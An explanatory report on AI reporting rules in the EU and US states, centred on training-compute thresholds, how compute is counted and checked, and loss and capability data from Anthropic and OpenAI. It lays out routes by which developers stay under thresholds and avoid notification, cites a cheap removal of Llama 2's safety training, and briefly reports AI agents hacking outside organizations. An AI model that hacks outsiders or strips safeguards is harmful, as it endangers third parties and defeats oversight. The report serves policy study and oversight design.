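# Will AI reporting rules built around training compute and public release miss new capability gains?

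## What triggers a report to government, and why computing was chosen

AI reporting rules are laws and orders that require developers of advanced AI models to notify a public authority, file documents with it, or publish information about a model. Each rule needs a reporting trigger, a fact about the model or its developer that determines who must report and when. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have mostly relied on how much computing went into training the model and whether the developer has released it. These triggers suited the models of 2023, which got most of their ability from one very large training run. Developers have since found ways to make models more capable that add little to the total computing used in training, or that take effect long before any release. It is unclear how much of this progress governments will learn about through the rules.

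### From training to release

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in a network that takes in text and produces text. The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text and software adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The resulting model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. Post-training, which covers all later training, makes it useful. The main methods are fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and software adjusts it according to a score.

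After training, the weights stay fixed. Running the model on a task is called inference. Developers usually add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory, repeated attempts or other agents. The company's own staff tend to use the model first, and this internal deployment can last for weeks or be permanent. The model is released when outsiders get access, through a paid service or by downloading the weights.

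The unit of computing is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model, while the speed of a chip, or of a cluster of chips working together, is measured in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that ideal rate, 10,000 such chips would need about five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP and a year to reach 10^26, the two compute thresholds in today's laws.

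A compute threshold can take effect earliest in a model's development, because a developer plans a large training run in advance and knows roughly how much compute it will use. US Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) therefore covered planned training as well as training under way. The EU's AI Act gives a provider at most two weeks to notify the European Commission that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it.

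Other reporting rules are triggered by release. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. In the copy of the law kept by the archive AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), deploying means making the model available to a third party, so use by the company's own employees does not count. The law requires less for internal use. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent.

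Some triggers are not tied to a fixed point on the path. A company-based trigger depends on the developer. SB 53, for example, reserves its heavier duties for firms with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A capability-based trigger depends on what a model can do in tests, so it can't apply until there is a model to test. Cluster reporting, which Executive Order 14110 also required, depends on the hardware, regardless of how the chips are used.

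### The main instruments

| Instrument | Main trigger | Training stages counted | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Planned or ongoing training above 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences); possession of a large cluster | Not specified | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Everything meant to raise capability before deployment, including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |
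| California SB 53 (2025) | Model above 10^26 FLOP, then release, internal-use assessments or an incident; some duties only above $500 million revenue | Original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (final version 2026) | Model above 10^26 FLOP, then release or an incident; disclosure statements from large developers | As in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
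| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Model above 10^26 FLOP; disclosure and audit duties for large developers | As in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| China's filing system (2023) | Offering a generative AI service to the public | None; computing plays no part | In force |

The California, New York and Illinois laws share key definitions. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the last round of amendments aligned New York's with California's, and the Illinois General Assembly wrote the same 10^26 threshold and list of training stages into its bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard. A model trained with too little compute to meet California's definition therefore falls outside all three laws.

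The laws differ in minor ways. Large developers in New York will have to file disclosure statements and renew them every two years, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. This should give the state a current list of companies even in a year without a new model. Illinois requires independent audits, a first for a US state AI law according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

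Federal policy selects models by capability instead. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs agencies to use a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models it covers. Developers may then give the government 30 days to examine a model before other trusted partners receive it. Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this leaves a gap if a major developer declines to take part.

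### The case for computing

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, wrote the fullest defense of compute thresholds. Their argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's pretraining loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text held out from its training data, so lower is better. A common form of the law is

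L = E + a · C^(−b)

where C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of computing removes, and a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to actual training runs. Each tenfold increase in C shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by the same factor.

Loss matters to governments mainly because models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous when they are misused or fail. These two links are looser than the one between compute and loss. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites the development of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in which early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test before performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Risk also depends on who is using a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler trace the chain from compute to loss to capability to risk, and conclude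 that training compute is "a very crude proxy for risk".

They still favored it, largely for practical reasons. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts from the model's design and the amount of data. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the weights or the data. A developer who cuts training compute to avoid the rule gets a worse model if it uses the same methods, but it could lower its score on some benchmark without harming the product much. The threshold also spares small developers. At their rough 2024 prices, a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in computing and a run of 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments.

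They proposed using a compute threshold only as an initial filter to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations and risk assessments would then determine what precautions each one needs. They compared this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of carrying out a full ecological risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds some concentration. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) limits the use of compute in the same way, arguing that it is too far removed from risk to decide whether an activity may go ahead. The EU's law fits this approach fairly well, because a provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP can still try to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

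Heim and Koessler advised counting only pretraining compute. The scaling laws they relied on describe pretraining, fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much computing (14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model), and measuring again after every round of fine-tuning would be a heavy burden. The EU and California did not follow this advice and also count later stages, which raises the separate problem of how to calculate the total in practice. The advice depends on the 1% figure, which described the models of 2024.

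### Hooker's objection and the reply

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds came from Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, so a fixed threshold is likely to fail. Hooker cited, among other evidence, a public leaderboard of open models. In two years, the best daily scores among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77%. Small models now regularly beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

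These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. They are based on parameter counts, but a small model trained on a great deal of data can use a lot of computing. They also concern open models well behind the frontier, and a rule aimed at the most capable systems has little relevance to those models.

Hooker's point about improvements made after pretraining is harder to answer. Better data, fine-tuning, longer inputs, search tools and extra computing at the time of use all improve a model while adding little or nothing to its training FLOP. Hooker cites an estimate that such techniques bring gains of 5 to 20 times. Heim and Koessler cite the same research and read it as equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, so the two sides agree on the size of the effect. The EU and California thresholds are only a factor of 10 apart. If the estimate is right, a gain at the top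 of the range would make a model just below the lower threshold equivalent to one above the higher threshold, with hardly any change in the training compute that the developer reports.

Hooker also writes that none of the policies included a reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26. Scaling laws predict loss, but attempts to predict particular abilities from scale have a poor record. Hooker proposes a moving threshold that would select roughly the top 5 to 10% of models each year, ranked on an index of several measures. This would also help with the opposite problem, that a fixed threshold covers more and more models as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. But a ranking also requires figures from developers whose models fall outside the top tenth, so someone would have to collect reports from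 far more companies than any of the present laws cover.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of a threshold, which is to sort models cheaply and early. They granted that algorithms improve and that the number would need updating, and they suggested a safety margin of about a factor of ten for future advances in post-training. But they doubted that such advances would let a model skip several generations of scaling, and they expected any weakening of the link between compute and capability to be gradual. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, argued that without some initial filter every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities. That would mean thousands of evaluations, and startups would suffer most. The article also addressed the worry, raised by OpenAI's o1 model, that training compute might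 stop being the main source of ability. It proposed counting reinforcement learning or even inference compute, or else covering any model as capable as those above the threshold. It called this last option "a bit of a fudge". The option also brings back some of the cost that the threshold was meant to save, since somebody has to test the models below it to find out which ones qualify.

The filter argument answers the complaint that compute is a crude measure, at least for harmless models that cross the compute threshold. Their developers do some paperwork and testing, and the second stage can clear them. The argument is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because nothing sends them to the second stage. The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model on other grounds, such as its data or number of users, but the Commission has to learn of the model first.

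### Five routes around the triggers

Capability can grow without triggering a report in at least five ways. Post-training can change what a model is able to do with little additional compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pretraining compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). More inference compute lets a finished model work longer on a problem, and this compute does not count toward the training total. A scaffold can connect a model to tools or to many copies of itself, and Hooker found no guidance on whether a threshold applies to each model or to the whole system. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can give a developer comparable abilities for far less compute than the stronger model took. Finally, a company can use a model internally for months, including to build its successor, before a release trigger applies.

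## The EU's 10^25 line: how training compute is counted and checked

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers ("providers") of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act leaves the tests for this to later rules. In the meantime, it presumes that a model qualifies once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

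The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the presumption. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, but they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### What the Commission learns, and when

Under the guidelines, a developer should estimate the total compute before it starts the main pretraining run. If the estimate is above the line, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If the estimate is below the line, the developer must track its compute use for as long as the model exists and notify the Commission if the total is going to cross the line.

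The notification states the training compute in FLOP to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how the developer arrived at the figure. The Commission can learn of a model months before release, but at that point it mainly learns the size of the training run. It gets information about the model's abilities if the developer contests the classification, because the developer should then submit benchmark results or forecasts. Planned safeguards are not valid grounds for removing the classification, and the developer's duties continue to apply while the Commission decides.

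A model below 10^25 also joins the systemic-risk class as soon as it has top-level capabilities. But according to the guidelines' footnotes, a developer currently has to notify the Commission only when a model crosses the line or when the developer makes a large modification to a model already in the class. So a developer whose model is below the line but equals the best in the world must follow the rules on systemic risk, yet has no duty to notify the Commission.

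The Commission can designate a model in this case, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The Act's criteria include the number of users, benchmark results and the number of parameters (the model's weights). The developer's duties then start when the Commission informs it of the designation, and it can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Act, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, also requires the Commission to publish a list of all models in the class. User numbers and most outside benchmark results exist only after release, so designation will usually come later than a notification would have.

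The amendments of 2026 left these rules in place. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus package postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still contains the duty to notify within two weeks.

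The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically. The same paper gives a doubling time of about six months for frontier training compute. At that rate compute grows tenfold in about 20 months, so raising the threshold once to 10^26 would offset less than two years of growth.

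### Two ways to count

The guidelines let a developer count the operations that the model's design requires, or work from the chips it used. The architecture-based method has a shortcut for dense language models, which use all their parameters on every token (a word or piece of a word):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Passing the token forward through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

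The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak they achieved.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good test because Meta published the inputs for both. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The first formula gives

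6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

For the second, Meta reported 30.84 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips (a GPU is the usual type of AI chip), or about 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision Meta used, so at full speed the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Meta put its utilization at 38 to 43%, which lowers the total to 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

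The hardware-based figure is thus 10 to 25% higher than the architecture-based one. A likely reason is that the GPU-hours include time when the chips were waiting or restarting, while Meta measured utilization when training was running normally. The two methods would agree if average utilization were about 35%. An outsider without Meta's utilization figure might use the 50% that the European Commission assumes in its worked examples and would get 5.5 × 10^25, about 45% above the architecture-based result.

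The difference between methods doesn't matter for Llama, which is far over the line by all of them. It would matter for a model that came to 9 × 10^24 by the first formula. With the same gap between methods, the second would give between 9.9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25, and the developer is free to use either method.

The guidelines allow an error of 30% in either direction, as long as the developer believes in good faith that its estimate is that accurate and documents its assumptions. A company whose best estimate is 9 × 10^24 has no duty to notify, even though the true value could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25 within that margin. Larger disagreements come from deciding which operations to include.

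### What goes into the total

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and that published estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run. The 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama is a figure of that kind. The Act's total is broader. Developers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

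| Counts toward 10^25 | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Evaluations and other purely diagnostic work |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any models whose weights the developer merges into the new one or uses as its starting point | Training a teacher model for distillation |
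| Any other compute that directly updates the model's weights | Training separate reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Experiments that help only through what staff learn from them |

The EU's rule on merged models closes a loophole by counting the compute used to produce the old weights toward the new model's total. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, to stay under a compute threshold. They include reusing parts of existing models and expanding a smaller model into a larger one.

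The largest arithmetic errors can occur with models that use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them on any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6 × P × D formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if P is the active parameters, a third of the threshold, and 6 × 10^25 if P is all the parameters, six times the threshold. The lower figure is correct, because the guidelines restrict the formula to dense models and otherwise count the operations that take place. An outsider needs the active parameter count to calculate it, but some companies publish neither that nor the total.

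Number precision causes a smaller problem. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and an H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. That keeps the rule simple, but anyone using the hardware method must know which precision the developer used at each stage, or the result can be wrong by a factor of two.

Failed runs are harder to classify. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch of Llama's pretraining. After a crash, a developer goes back to the last saved copy of the weights and repeats the lost steps. The lost steps were part of the real run, not an exploratory experiment, but they did not contribute to the final weights. The guidelines have no specific rule for this case. The architecture-based method leaves the lost steps out, while the hardware-based method includes them unless the developer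 subtracts them.

The treatment of reinforcement learning matters more, because developers now rely on it heavily. The guidelines' annex on counting does not name it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer may train it on only a few of them. This closely resembles the annex's example of synthetic data, in which a developer generates 100 samples, keeps the best 10 and must count the compute for all 100. If the same model generates the samples and trains once on those it keeps, each token takes about 2 operations per parameter to generate and about 6 to train on. For samples of equal length, generating all 100 takes 200 units of work and training on the best 10 takes 60. A developer who applied the shortcut formula only to the tokens it trained on would miss more than three quarters of the total.

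The guidelines also treat everything a developer does to a model after the main pretraining run, before or after release, as work on the same model. This makes the count stricter for a model below the line, because each round of later training adds to its total. But it also means that even a large gain from post-training does not require a new notification if the Commission already knows about the model. The developer must keep its risk assessment and documentation up to date, and the Commission would have to learn of the gain from those or from the reports that companies send under the EU's voluntary code of practice.

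### The one-third rule

Many companies start from a model that others trained. In the Commission's view, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is again compute, and the modification must use more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is about 1.3 × 10^25, which is more than the Act's 10^25 threshold. A company that uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train its own new model must therefore notify the Commission, but it doesn't have to if it uses the same amount to improve Llama. The one-third limit also rises with the original model's compute. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it would be about 1.7 × 10^26.

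The European Commission set the limit relative to the original model's training compute so that it would not favor small models. Training on a given set of data takes more compute if the model is larger, so a fixed limit would catch modest changes to large models and miss extensive changes to small ones. Companies that do not know the original's training compute and cannot estimate it use a fixed limit instead. If the original is in the systemic-risk class, that limit is a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24. In Llama's case, a company that knew the real figure would have a limit almost four times as high. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used only a fixed limit. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that fine-tuning with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have made a new covered model.

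Whether notification is required can also depend on who does the further training. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of further training. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company must notify. If a second company does the further training instead, it uses only 22% of the original compute, which is too little to make it a provider. Neither company then has to notify, even though the finished model is the same.

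Modifications that use little compute fall far below the limit. At 1% of the original compute, the usual share in Heim and Koessler's figures, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B would take 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a thirtieth of the limit. Some effective changes need far less than 1%. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with a single GPU and less than $200. The base model had taken about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so the one-third limit would be 2.8 × 10^23. An A100 chip running for a week at top speed performs less than a thousandth of that. The change removed the main obstacle to misusing the model without making it smarter, and systemic risk is one of the Commission's three stated concerns here.

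Since the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that someone who made such a change is a provider. But it would have to find out about the change some other way, because the rule doesn't require anyone to report it. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may reach the limit today and call the criterion "primarily forward-looking". The criterion suits a future in which companies use huge amounts of compute to modify other firms' models, but it does little about dangerous modifications that use little compute.

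### Who can check the number

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and order the model withdrawn from the EU market. Fines go up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the developer.

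The Office's "first tool of choice" is technical discussions with developers, with formal powers in reserve, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Office soon used those powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties.

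Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in an October speech that the requests dealt with issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. She did not mention training compute. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which quotes the speech, also reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act applies to models still in testing. In its first months, the Office focused largely on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organizations (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

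If the Office doubted a declared figure, it would have to rely mostly on documents from the company. Testing the model would not help much, because tests measure what a model can do, not how much compute went into training it. The weights reveal only the number of parameters, which is one of the two inputs to the architecture formula. The Office could ask for training logs and invoices. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may be the most likely way for a deliberate false statement to be discovered. Before August the Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the Swiss think tank Pour Demain judged the projected staffing inadequate and called for at least 160 people on general-purpose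 models alone by 2030.

Pour Demain and two other groups raised the subject again in an open letter to EU leaders in November. According to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they object that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including the ones about compute.

Outside researchers already estimate training compute. The best-known estimates come from Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of AI models. When a company publishes parameters and tokens, Epoch can use the same formula as the Commission. Otherwise it works from reports about chips, training time or cost, or compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. Epoch grades its estimates by confidence. It expects the best to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, the next within a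 factor of 10 and the most speculative within a factor of 30. Even in the best grade, an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP represents a range from about 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25, which includes the threshold. Such estimates are good enough to show that a leading developer has not notified the Commission of a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, but they could not settle a dispute about a model near the threshold.

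Another weakness of estimating training compute from benchmark scores is that it assumes the usual relationship between compute and ability. If a developer finds a method that gives much more ability for the same compute, the estimate will be too high, and it can't show that the relationship has changed.

The remaining option is to verify the training run itself by technical means. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the proposals by how close they are to use. Cloud companies' billing records can be used now. They show which chips a customer used and for how long, which supplies two of the four numbers in the hardware formula. The chip's specifications supply a third. But each cloud company sees only its own customers, and the records do not cover developers that train in their own data centers. Software that recognizes AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic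 has reached 95% accuracy in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer who is trying to disguise the work.

A meter inside the chip would measure the operations directly. H100 chips already contain counters that track FLOP, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and the owner can access them through the chip's own control software. Tamper-resistant versions need more research. The paper estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have them. Even if work had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, such meters would not be widespread before late 2031. A meter would also count everything the chip does, so someone would still have to separate the training that counts under the guidelines from the evaluations and experiments that do not.

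Proof of training, which the paper places among the least mature mechanisms, would link the declared run to the finished model. In the version Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals, along with a record of the data and settings used in between. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training and checks that it leads from one saved copy to the next. This would make it hard to pass off a large run as a small one. Repeating the steps exactly is difficult because large clusters do not always produce identical results from identical inputs. The inspector also needs access to data that companies guard closely. Finally, the check starts from the data the developer supplies. If generating that data took a lot of compute, as it may in reinforcement learning, a valid proof could still leave out most of the compute the EU wants to count.

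## Claude and GPT models since 2024: gains that training compute does not show

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, in many cases much less. These included models that advanced the frontier of AI capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, notes that California and New York both set their training-compute thresholds at 10^26. AI companies usually keep such figures secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing this one put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

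McCandlish gave no figures for individual models and did not explain how Anthropic counts compute. In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong forum poster backslashN (2026) reports a later clarification that the total includes post-training and reinforcement learning. Even so, reinforcement learning uses compute in two ways, to generate attempts at a task and then to update the weights. For example, a model might take 5 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain and 2 × 10^25 to update during reinforcement learning. If its developer generated ten attempts for each one it trained on, generating them would take about another 6.7 × 10^25. The total would be 7 × 10^25 without generation and about 1.4 × 10^26 with it, so the model would exceed California's threshold only if generation were counted.

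It is also unclear which models McCandlish meant. Vladimir Nesov, who has published estimates of large training runs, replied to backslashN that the wording allows Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, to be above 10^26, and probably the next size down, Opus 5.5. He now thinks that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below that threshold. He had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models, three times the threshold, and an official who relied on that estimate would have assumed that California's law covered them.

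Such models escape California's SB 53 because their total training compute stays below 10^26 FLOP, even though the law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total. Anthropic may still publish safety information about them, but SB 53 does not require a transparency report for a model below the threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP requires a notification under the EU rules but nothing under SB 53. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for the American rules.

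### More ability from each operation

Better training methods let a developer reach the same pretraining loss with fewer operations. Developers clean their data more carefully, for example, or design networks that use only some of their parameters on each token. Researchers describe the gain as a multiplier, m, on the compute in the scaling law:

L = E + a · (m · C)^(−b)

The loss depends on m · C, which researchers call effective compute, while the laws count only C. If m triples, a model that would have needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP reaches the same loss with 10^26. Nesov guesses that new methods tripled effective compute in 2026, and that Fable 5, which Anthropic trained before it had them, might have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If so, an equally good model would take about 10^26 today.

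Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published more of the company's data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) on the day of McCandlish's statement. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research. Compute would remain perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use a lot of it.

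The EU counts compute used to generate private synthetic data but not compute used for exploratory experiments, and neither appears in California's list of stages. A company could therefore use far more than 10^26 FLOP looking for a better method and then apply it in a training run below the threshold.

Compute thresholds still apply to the biggest runs. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next large model until 2027, and Nesov expects that model to take roughly 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, 15 times California's threshold. But once a company has the better methods, it can also use them in smaller models, and competitors may copy or rediscover them. An H100 chip at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so 10,000 of them could complete a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the threshold, in about five months. backslashN worries that plans for international agreements assume dangerous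 models need clusters too large to hide.

A pretrained model has read both good and bad solutions to many problems, and it continues a text in whatever way seems likely. Reinforcement learning makes the good solutions more likely, for example by rewarding programs that pass certain tests. The model learns to use what it already knows more reliably, and often to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Reinforcement learning adds to training compute, but a developer that starts from a good pretrained model does not have to repeat the pretraining.

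### What the loss curves show

OpenAI had published its own data two weeks earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, called for developers to adopt pretraining loss as a common measure of progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reported the loss as log-perplexity:

loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it)

For each of the N tokens in a held-out text, p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is the average of the logarithms of those probabilities, with the sign reversed. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.761 to about 47%.

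OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on text from its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to models that reason in writing, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception.

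Kaplan replied with Anthropic's curve and with capability scores for both companies' models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心 gives these values:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
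| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased model of November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The losses are comparable only within each company, because Anthropic and OpenAI each test on their own code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that only the slopes of the two curves can be compared.

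Claude Sonnet gained 10.5 points between versions 3.5 and 3.7 with no visible change in loss. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o, although its loss was only 0.002 lower. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 equals about a year and a half of progress at the faster rate, or more than three and a half years at the slower one.

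GPT-4.5 is an even clearer case, because it predicted text better than o3 (its loss was lower) but scored 12 points lower. The same may be true of an unreleased Anthropic model from August 2026. It had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower score (175.8 against 177.4), though a gap that small could be noise.

Anthropic calculated the scores itself, testing Claude in its best internal setup but OpenAI's models only as customers get them. The unequal setups cannot explain the differences among OpenAI's own models. Epoch AI's public index also gives values similar to Anthropic's, with 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3. It is less clear how much of the gain came from training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3, but o1 and o3 also use more inference compute on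 each answer.

The Sonnet models show how little a regulator might learn from notifications. All three have equal losses, which suggests but does not prove that they share one round of pretraining. If they do, the EU's guidelines would treat them as a single model. A developer that repeated the sequence today above 10^25 FLOP would then notify the Commission once, with no further notification for the 10.5-point gain.

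### OpenAI's faster progress in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in early 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. A drop of 0.1 would take about four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one.

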